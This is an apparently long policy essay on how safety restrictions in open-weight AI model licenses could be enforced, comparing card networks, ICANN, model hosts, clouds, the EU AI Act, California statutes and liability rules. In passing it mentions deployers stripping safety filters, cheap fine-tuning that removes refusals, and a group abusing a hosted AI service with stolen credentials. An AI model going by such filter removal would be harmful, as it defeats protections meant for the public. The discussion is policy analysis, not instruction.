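The method depends on the wording of every contract in the chain. Hackers attacked Spec's, a Texas liquor retailer, in 2012 and 2013, and the card networks charged its processor, First Data, millions of dollars. First Data tried to recover the money by withholding proceeds from Spec's card sales. Spec's won in the Sixth Circuit in June 2019, as its lawyers at Haynes and Boone (2019) announced. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* explains that Spec's wasn't liable for the charges and First Data had broken the contract by withholding the proceeds.

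First Data therefore bore the cost of a gap in its contract, which gives any processor a good reason to draft more carefully. By contrast, a company that leaves a safety license's restrictions out of its own terms usually loses nothing.

### Domain registrars

ICANN accredits companies called registrars, such as GoDaddy, to sell domain names. The operator of .com may accept registrations only from accredited registrars. A registrar that loses its accreditation can no longer sell names in .com or most other widely used endings.

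The accreditation contract has become stricter over time. Since April 2024, a registrar with good evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing or malware has had to act promptly to stop or disrupt the abuse. If ICANN can't resolve a complaint informally, it publishes a notice of breach, usually giving the registrar 21 days to fix the problem. It can then suspend the registrar's right to sell new names or end its accreditation. ICANN ended RegisterFly's accreditation in 2007, after many complaints from customers. About 850,000 domain names moved to GoDaddy, so ICANN could punish the registrar without taking its customers' websites offline.

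ICANN also has a flow-down clause that works. It requires registrars to make every customer accept a policy for resolving trademark disputes. If someone in one country registers a name that imitates a brand in another, the brand's owner can file a complaint with an approved body such as the World Intellectual Property Organization, which charges $1,500 for a simple case. A panel decides from written submissions, typically within a couple of months. If the owner wins, the registrar cancels or transfers the name unless the customer goes to court within ten business days. The decision takes effect even if the customer is anonymous or lives where no court would enforce a foreign judgment, because the registrar controls the record.

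ICANN's power has limits that matter for AI. Its contracts cover a site's name, so the operator of a fraudulent site can register another name, perhaps under a country's own ending, such as .ru, where ICANN's contracts with registrars don't apply. A trademark panel can decide a case by looking at a name and a website, but someone has to inspect the running system to find out whether an AI deployer has turned off a filter.

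### Who could cut off an AI deployer?

Unlike a website, which needs its entry in the domain records every day, a deployer that has downloaded a model never needs the licensor again. The foundation would therefore need help from gatekeepers, the services that a deployer still depends on and that can cut it off.

Hugging Face has some of this power as the most popular place to publish weights. Its rules include bans on malware, unlawful material and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Publishers can also require users to give contact details and accept terms before downloading a model, which would help the foundation prove a contract. In June 2022, Hugging Face used its own rules to block downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive forum. The underlying model's licensor had no use restriction to enforce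 because the model was licensed under Apache 2.0.

But it tolerates a lot, including the thousands of variants without safeguards that 10a Labs found openly available on the site. People can also publish elsewhere. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes how Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host to complain to.

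Card companies have already influenced one model host. Users of Civitai, a site for image-generation models, had been uploading models of celebrities, many of them used to make pornography. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but its card processor dropped it anyway because it allowed explicit AI images. The pressure changed Civitai's rules within weeks, faster than a lawsuit could have, though two months after the ban 404 Media reported that people had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

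Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold, so most deployers would rent machines to run it. NTIA expects takedown requests to work better on large, heavily used models because these tend to run in commercial data centers. A 27-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3.8-27B needs only about 14 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on a good gaming graphics card, so a deployer can avoid the cloud by choosing a smaller model.

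Amazon's cloud rules ban illegal activity and attacks on other people's systems, and the company does cut customers off. In January 2021 it suspended Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month and then returned on another company's servers.

Cloud companies often don't know what their customers are doing. In September 2025, Microsoft ended some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and hadn't looked at the customer's content. It might not have acted without the newspaper's investigation. A company that rents out bare machines may not even know which model runs on them.

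Companies that sell access to hosted models are better placed to enforce their rules, because every request passes through their systems. Amazon Bedrock, which offers many open-weight models, checks automatically for abuse and forbids customers from deliberately bypassing safety filters. In December 2024 Microsoft went to court over this kind of conduct, suing a group that had used stolen customer credentials to generate harmful images with its hosted AI service. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and the company later named members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. But that group needed Microsoft's service, whereas someone who loses an account for an open-weight model can buy access elsewhere or rent a machine and run the weights.

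The Kimi and Qwen revenue clauses already require the largest of these sellers to negotiate agreements, which a licensor could try to use to recruit them. The licensor would then be in Visa's position and the seller in the bank's. However, a cloud company that dislikes the terms can promote a different model, while shops can't easily do without Visa.

App stores can impose rules on consumer AI apps. Google requires Android apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results inside the app, and Apple reviews apps before it lists them. In April 2024, Apple removed several apps that offered to create nude images of real people after 404 Media identified them. However, the developers could still have offered the same service on a website, and a group using a model to attack hospitals doesn't need an app store.

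Gatekeepers can also block too much, because they lose little money by dropping a small customer. In July 2025 the game store Itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment companies raised concerns about some of them, so developers of legal games lost sales too. A foundation that relied on gatekeepers could report a deployer to them but couldn't make them act, or stop them from penalizing conduct the license allows.

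### Putting a statute behind the license

Legislatures sometimes make private rules legally binding. Since 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept payment cards to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. California came closer to a safety license with its AI Transparency Act, which is meant to help people recognize AI-generated images, video and audio.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) makes developers put a hidden marker in the content their systems generate, identifying the system that made it. A licensee could change the system so that it no longer adds the marker. The Act originally addressed this through license terms. A developer with more than a million monthly users had to require licensees, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add the marker. If the developer learned that a licensee had disabled the marker, it had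 to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

A developer that broke these rules owed $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. The state's lawyers could also seek an injunction against a licensee that carried on after losing its license.

This design dealt with several weaknesses of the model safety term. The duty to stop came from the statute, so nobody had to prove that copyright covers the weights. The developer also couldn't quietly forgive a large customer. But revocation is hard to reconcile with the most common licenses. Apache 2.0 grants an "irrevocable" copyright license, so a developer that used it would already have promised not to do what the Act required.

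These rules applied for less than two months. They took effect on August 2, 2026, and an amendment, SB 1000, replaced them on September 30. Under the new text, published by CalMatters (2026), the process has four steps:

1. When a developer licenses its system, it tells the licensee what the Act requires.
2. If it knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the license or send the licensee a notice.
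3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it and offering it to others, and to report which it did.
4. If the developer gets no report, or learns from the report that the licensee did neither, it must inform California's Attorney General.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the amendment also removed the threshold of a million users, so the Act now covers much smaller developers. Developers don't have to monitor licensees, so the process starts only if the developer finds out about a change.

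A private foundation could help by sending the original developer evidence of any modified model it found without the marker. The developer would then struggle to deny that it knew. The foundation couldn't sue if the developer did nothing. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explained in August that only public authorities could enforce the Act, and the amendment didn't change that.

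The penalty is still $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for developers, so one that ignored a known violation for 30 days could owe $150,000. The daily count doesn't expressly cover licensees, and the amended penalty section no longer includes specific power to seek injunctions against them. The person who removed the marker may therefore face a milder penalty than the developer that failed to report it. An anonymous modifier isn't "identifiable", so the developer has nobody to notify. The marker rule also doesn't cover text, so it leaves out language models used to write malware.

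From January 1, 2027, the Act will also bar sites that let Californians download model weights from knowingly offering a system that doesn't add the markers. Hugging Face will then have a legal duty to act as a gatekeeper, though again only for models it knows don't add them.

In 2024, NTIA listed a stronger measure, "pre-release model licensing," among the steps the federal government might take if the risks grew. Here a license means a government permit to release a model, not the terms a developer attaches to it. The government could also require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA didn't recommend either step at the time because it found too little evidence of extra risk from open models, but it wanted the government to keep the option.

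Under a permit system, the government could review the developer's own license and refuse a permit unless the license contained a clear safety term and named someone with the right and the money to enforce it. That would stop developers in the country from escaping the term by choosing the MIT license. Developers abroad could still publish without a permit. NTIA also reports that some people consider publishing model weights protected speech under the US Constitution.

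### Private bodies under public supervision

Governments could instead leave much of the regulating to private companies and supervise those companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to meet them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licenses of those that failed.

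Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed technical rules for AI. Their plan has private firms write those rules but doesn't let anyone opt out, which is the main difference from a model license.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, proposed a voluntary version. Private bodies licensed by the government would publish safety standards and audit developers about once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it wouldn't be protected if a model escaped its control. Ball worries that a single powerful agency would become a target for every group that wants to slow AI down for its own reasons, such as professions that fear the competition.

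Both plans focus on developers, so neither directly controls someone who downloads a model and removes its filter. A certifier could still require a developer to include a safety term in the license for its weights and pay to enforce that term. The developer would have a reason to accept because of Ball's legal protection, which a foundation acting alone can't offer.

California considered a bill, SB 813, that was much like Ball's plan. It began in February 2025 under the title "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations", according to Plural Policy's *SB 813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version that could have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. By January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which names the organization Fathom as the bill's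 source.

The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, contains neither the legal protection nor the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. No developer or deployer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

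California kept the certified private bodies but removed the reward for using them. A company might still want an audit to reassure customers or help its defense in court, but a careless company has little reason to pay for one. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia.

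### Would developers choose the easiest certifier?

If developers can choose their certifier, they may pick the least demanding one. Certifiers that need customers would then compete to be lenient. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Supporters of these plans reply that the government can withdraw a lax certifier's license. Suppose a certifier has 50 clients that each pay $200,000 a year. If it passes one client that should have failed, it keeps that client's $200,000 but risks losing its entire $10 million income. Cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of losing the license exceeds 2%. Under Ball's plan, all of that certifier's clients would also lose their legal protection, so careful developers would want to avoid a certifier with a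 poor reputation.

This works less well for frontier AI, where there are only a few large developers. If a certifier has three clients of equal size, it loses a third of its income by failing one. The chance of losing its license would have to exceed 33% to deter it from passing a client that should fail. Regulators might also hesitate to withdraw a license if that would expose several of the country's leading AI companies to lawsuits at once.

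The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a better solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

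California's law forbids verification organizations to accept payment that depends on the result, but the company under review can still choose the organization and pay its fee. An organization that gives a harsh assessment may not get hired again. Even an independent investigator may need the company's resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate an OpenAI incident, on credits that OpenAI paid for.

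Rechecking a certifier's work is also harder for an AI model than for a factory's chimney, where an inspector can measure the same pollutant again and compare the numbers. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, points out that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know about AI systems. When two certifiers disagree about a model, the government may not be able to tell which was lenient.

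### Private enforcement or public regulation?

Some of these arrangements bind companies because they agreed to the rules, and others because a legislature imposed them. The distinction isn't always clear. ICANN, for example, performed its central functions under a contract with the US government until 2016.

| Arrangement | Why companies obey | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Card networks | They need card payments. | Private enforcement, backed by statute in Nevada |
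| ICANN's contracts | Registrars need accreditation to sell most domain names. | Private enforcement with a public origin |
| Model hosts, clouds and app stores | They may lose an account or a listing, though they can often go elsewhere. | Private enforcement |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Public lawyers can seek penalties. | Public regulation that uses developers to pass on notices and report violations |
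| Government permits for models | They couldn't legally release a model without one. | Public regulation |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | The law would require them to hire a private regulator. | Public regulation carried out by private firms |
| Ball's certified bodies | They would want protection from lawsuits. | Voluntary private regulation with a public reward |
| SB 813's verification organizations | They may want a trusted audit. | Voluntary private auditing under public standards |

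Through the audit clause suggested earlier, a foundation could require large deployers to hire one of California's designated organizations and send the foundation the auditor's conclusion. The state would then vouch for the auditor's competence, and the foundation wouldn't need its own team of engineers. But the audit duty would still bind only deployers who had accepted the license.

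## What can a regulator do that a license enforcer cannot?

A license enforcer usually has to wait for a breach and then sue, but a regulator can demand precautions and check them before anything goes wrong. Economists have compared these approaches for decades, mostly in work on accidents and pollution. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, with safety regulation, in which an authority tells them what precautions to take. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people causing it could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

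The filter clause in the safety license's model safety term sets a precaution in advance, as a regulation does, but the foundation has to go to court to enforce it, just as an accident victim has to go to court to recover damages.

A deployer normally knows its own customers and products better than any official, which is a reason to let it choose its precautions and pay if they fail. But it may know much less about the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that people who modify a model often have only partial knowledge of how its developer built it. A government can compare models from many developers and may have secret intelligence about people trying to misuse those models.

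Many violators would also escape a lawsuit, because investigators can rarely connect an attack to a particular model, let alone to the company that ran it.

Liability costs little to run when accidents are rare, because people pay lawyers only after something goes wrong, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. Inspection still makes sense for frontier developers because there are so few of them, but it makes less sense for the many organizations that adapt their models. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organizations to 18,000 during 2023.

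Shavell concluded that the law is mostly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Misuse of a frontier model looks more like pollution than like a car crash, because the harm can be enormous, its source is hard to trace, and the person responsible may have little money. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both generally works best.

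### When the harm exceeds the deployer's assets

People who can't pay for all the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person can lose at most $30,000, so the other $70,000 doesn't affect any decision about safety. A power company with assets of $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

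For a deployer deciding whether to run a safety filter, the expected yearly saving in damages is

q × (p₀ − p₁) × the smaller of A and H

where q is the chance that victims sue successfully, p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of an attack without and with the filter, A is the deployer's assets and H is the harm.

Suppose an attack would do $100 million of harm, and the filter cuts the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.2%. The filter then prevents $800,000 of harm a year on average and costs $50,000 a year to run, so everyone else would want the deployer to run it.

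| Deployer's assets | Yearly saving if victims always sue successfully | Yearly saving if they succeed one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $16,000 | $1,600 |
| $20 million | $160,000 | $16,000 |
| $100 million | $800,000 | $80,000 |

The deployer with $2 million would save money by leaving the filter off, even if victims were certain to sue it and win after an attack. If victims win only one time in ten, the deployer with $20 million would leave it off too.

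It is better to penalize a deployer for leaving the filter off than for an attack. If the deployer has a 50% chance of getting caught and the penalty is $200,000, leaving the filter off costs it $100,000 on average, twice the price of running the filter. A company with $2 million could pay that penalty. A safety license could do this in principle, since its filter clause applies before any attack. But an American court probably wouldn't enforce a $200,000 penalty for a foundation that had lost nothing, and the foundation couldn't detect even half of the violations on private systems. A legislature can give a regulator the power to impose the fine and inspect those systems.

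Insurance could also help, because an insurer that has to pay for an attack will want to check that the filter is running. Shavell expects insurers to reward precautions they can check cheaply, such as an installed safety device. But the person with $30,000 has little reason to buy full coverage, since seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise bear. A license could require large deployers to carry insurance, though the license would again bind only those who accepted it.

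### Making rules and covering everyone

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the models themselves. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning anyone who puts such a model on the EU market under their own name, even for free. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained formal power to investigate these providers and enforce their duties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. They must test the models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models to the category.

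California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As Chae and colleagues note, its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027.

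These laws apply whether or not a developer consents. The EU's rules cover a company in Beijing if it offers its model in the EU. The Commission can also update the rules, for example by changing the compute threshold as technology develops. Unlike GPL users, developers can't choose to stay under the old version.

A safety license has no force until a licensor adopts it, and most popular open-weight models carry permissive licenses instead. The market doesn't seem to reward caution either. Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's popularity and the amount of safety information in its documentation.

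A regulator can apply the same duty to every open-weight model. The model safety term applies only where a licensor adopts it, so even wide adoption might achieve little. If nine of ten models that can do the same job carry the term, a deployer who dislikes it can use the tenth, which undoes much of the effect of the other nine licenses. The term has more influence if it covers a model that is clearly better than the rest, but that lead may last only until a rival releases something as good under the permissive MIT license.

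Developers can avoid a regulator by staying out of its market, as MiniMax did when it excluded the EU from one model's license. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, if a developer clearly rules out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway becomes the provider and takes on the developer's duties.

### Europe's exemption for open models

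EU law gives developers a small reason to prefer permissive license terms. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

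To qualify, the license must let people obtain the model without payment, use it for any purpose, and freely modify and redistribute it, according to a summary on LexBlog. For safety, the guidelines allow developers to verify users' identities and to include specific license terms that restrict high-risk uses, as long as those terms are proportionate.

The model safety term would probably meet the guidelines only in part. They seem to allow narrow safety restrictions such as its ban on cyberattacks. Its clauses requiring a filter and a test of every modified version are harder to reconcile with a free right to modify and redistribute. Kimi K3's license would probably fail because it makes some large companies negotiate a separate agreement.

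This matters mainly for smaller models. A model with systemic risk can't qualify for the exemption under any license, so its developer loses nothing under EU law by adding strict safety terms. The developer also gains little. The Commission won't remove a model from the systemic-risk category just because its provider has taken precautions, although those precautions can count toward the provider's duty to reduce risk.

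Providers without the exemption must tell companies that build on their models about any acceptable use policy, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. License text often disappears when a model passes to another company, so this requirement would help safety terms reach that company. But providers don't have to include safety restrictions in the policy.

### Obtaining information

The Commission can demand documents from a provider without first showing that the provider has done anything wrong. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine, The Next Web reports. A license enforcer in the United States would normally have to file a plausible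 lawsuit before it could compel anything similar, unless the deployer had agreed to audits.

The state laws add deadlines. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. SB 53 also protects certain employees who tell the authorities about catastrophic dangers, but someone who reports a license breach to a private foundation may not have the same legal protection.

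These reporting duties fall on developers, who may not know about an incident on someone else's machine. If a company in Ohio discovers that criminals have used its copy of an open-weight model, Moonshot or Meta has nothing to report unless the company tells them. The model safety term puts the duty on the deployer who learns of the harm. In principle this fills a gap in the statutes, though the duty would be hard to enforce.

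A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US federal government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the resulting review apparently excludes open-weight models, after a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. If so, the review leaves out the models that the government can't withdraw after release.

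### Stopping dangerous conduct in time

Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, without having to prove that anyone has been hurt. A foundation seeking a preliminary injunction from an American court would have to show that it was itself likely to suffer harm that money couldn't repair.

The US government has already acted faster than most courts could. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but developers now know what can happen if they don't cooperate. The withdrawal worked because Anthropic ran the models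 on machines it controlled.

Regulators don't always move quickly. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says it may use its formal powers if these aren't enough. Christoph compares the office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened a case against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year.

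### Punishing offenders

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. By comparison, statutory damages for infringing a copyright in the weights would normally not exceed $150,000. American state laws set lower limits than the Commission's. California's is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

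A public regulator generally doesn't keep its fines, so it has less reason to prefer easy cases than a foundation funded by penalties. But a heavy fine works no better than heavy damages against someone who can't pay, such as a modifier with €5,000 in the bank who is fined €15 million. For serious crimes, including cyberattacks, state prosecutors can also seek prison sentences, which a license enforcer cannot.

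### Answering to the public

A provider that the Commission fines can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, and the elected European Parliament can question the Commission about its choices. Elected attorneys general enforce the California and New York laws. A foundation answers to its board, its donors and perhaps the licensor that appointed it. If it decides not to pursue a dangerous deployer, the people at risk have no vote and usually cannot appeal.

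Some public bodies disclose too little about their work. MacCarthy calls the US federal review secretive and says little is known about it. The public can't judge whether officials assess models carefully or treat some companies more leniently than others. A foundation that published its criteria, settlements and accounts would be more open. But it could stop publishing at any time unless its charter or the license prevented it, while courts and legislatures can eventually force a government to explain itself.

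### What regulators can't do

A recall order can remove a model from Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, but it can't delete the copies on people's own machines, so a regulator's best chance to act comes before the developer releases the model. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release. For open-weight models, the code puts more emphasis on precautions before release and on warning the people who will build on them.

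MacCarthy argues that banning dangerous open models would still be worthwhile. Most people get models from a host such as Hugging Face or run them on rented machines, and US law can reach both kinds of company. A ban would push the models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary businesses, much as gun bans reduce the number of guns without eliminating them. The argument is more convincing for the largest models than for models people can run at home. MacCarthy also accepts that US law can't easily reach companies and data centers abroad.

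Police can get search warrants and ask other countries for help, so they will identify some anonymous uploaders that a foundation never could. Others will escape public authorities too, and a duty to register with a regulator has no more effect on someone who hides their identity than a duty to obey a license.

The rules for people who modify models are especially limited. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

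That test leaves out nearly everyone who removes safeguards. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier becomes a provider only by using more than 10²⁵. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A modifier would then need under 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a thirtieth of the threshold, and could still remove the model's refusals. The Commission admits that few current modifications may meet its test. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes a model's systemic risk however much compute is used, but its FAQ treats the one-third rule as the deciding factor.

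Companies that deploy AI in Europe have other duties, such as disclosing deepfakes. None of these clearly requires the company in the running example to keep a filter on a model it downloaded, and neither does California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

### Should the law cover modifiers directly?

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to close this gap. Governments could regulate modifiers, make the original developers guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law.

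Regulating those who modify models would let an authority act against whoever created the danger. It would also bring thousands of start-ups, researchers and hobbyists under supervision. Some would stop modifying models, and others would ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect anyone to check.

Putting the duty on the original developer keeps the number of regulated companies small. But Williams and colleagues concede that many possible measures, such as checking customers' identities and restricting how they fine-tune, are impractical for open models. The regulator might also have no power over whoever modified the model if the developer's precautions failed.

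One proposal recommends starting with guidance and duties on original developers, then adding duties for a small group of modifiers if the evidence supports it. Under its proposed test, if the original model was regulated, a modifier would have duties after knowingly and significantly altering its safeguards, or if there was another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. A modifier covered by the test would have to register, describe the change and its purpose, and show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that new safeguards had dealt with it.

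This test suits the running example much better than the one-third rule, because it depends on what the modifier did to the safeguards. The modifier who removed the filter would have to register, no matter how little computing power that took. A careful company that fine-tuned a model on medical records would usually have no new duties. Williams and colleagues say the idea needs more research, and they found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm. That may be because harm is rare, or because nobody can tell which model an offender used.

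### Where licenses do better

A safety license could now cover anyone who modifies a model. The model safety term requires a test before anyone shares a modified version, no matter how much computing power the change took or how small the original model was. The statutes, by contrast, mostly apply above thresholds of 10²³, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

Licensors can also move faster than regulators. A developer that learns of a new kind of attack on Monday can add a clause to the license for a model it releases on Friday. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the Commission had to wait until August 2026 to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act more than a year before it takes effect. However, licensors have this advantage only for new releases, because people who already have an older model can keep using it on the old terms.

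A change of government can't repeal a license. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced AI to report to the federal government, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Deployers who accepted a safety term in a 2023 license would still be bound by it today. The licensor could drop the term from its next model's license, but so far American elections have changed federal AI policy just as easily.

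Expertise is harder to compare. The developer knows its model best, and a foundation working closely with the developer could write more precise terms than a legislature. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk as small and says few independent experts could evaluate such models. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A private foundation might hire more quickly and pay better, but the free-software enforcers' budgets suggest it would have far fewer people.

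Licenses can also bind companies in other countries, which statutes often can't. The EU has no authority over an Indonesian company that serves only Indonesians, but a foundation could take that company to arbitration if it had accepted a license with an arbitration clause. This is the strongest legal advantage of a license, though it depends on the company's consent.

### Strict liability for published weights

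A legislature could also leave precautions to developers and make them pay when their models cause a disaster. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a draft bill for legislators to adopt. It would make developers strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The institute argues that victims can't prove it because the evidence is inside the laboratories.

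The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applies only if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. For five years after publishing a model's weights, a developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any deployment or modified version. Victims could sue directly, and state attorneys general could seek penalties.

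The bill would change the licensor's incentives. Today, a developer that publishes weights loses little when a stranger removes the filter. Under the bill, it could owe billions if that stranger's version caused a catastrophe, which would give it good reason to write a strong safety term, choose safeguards that are harder to remove and pay a foundation to watch deployers. The draft also voids contracts that make others cover the developer's liability, so the developer couldn't pass this cost to its customers that way.

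A developer might also decide not to publish its model's weights. Suppose it estimates a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the open model will contribute to a $20 billion catastrophe. Its expected liability over five years is $100 million. If it expects to earn $30 million from publishing the weights, it will keep them private. That is the right decision if the estimate is sound and nobody else benefits much. But researchers and start-ups might gain $500 million from the open model, and the developer leaves most of that out of its calculation.

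The bill exempts deployers from its strict liability, so the company that knowingly runs an unfiltered model would face no new claim, though ordinary negligence law would still apply. The high threshold also excludes the $100 million attack in the earlier example, unless it disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which is very difficult if the attacker ran it privately.

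The developer might not be able to pay either. A company with $200 million would treat a $1 billion liability like one of $200 million, for the same reason that Shavell's injurer ignored the last $70,000. A legislature could require developers to buy insurance before publishing weights, which would give the insurer a reason to examine the model. To set a sensible premium, the insurer would have to estimate how likely strangers were to misuse a model that nobody could withdraw.
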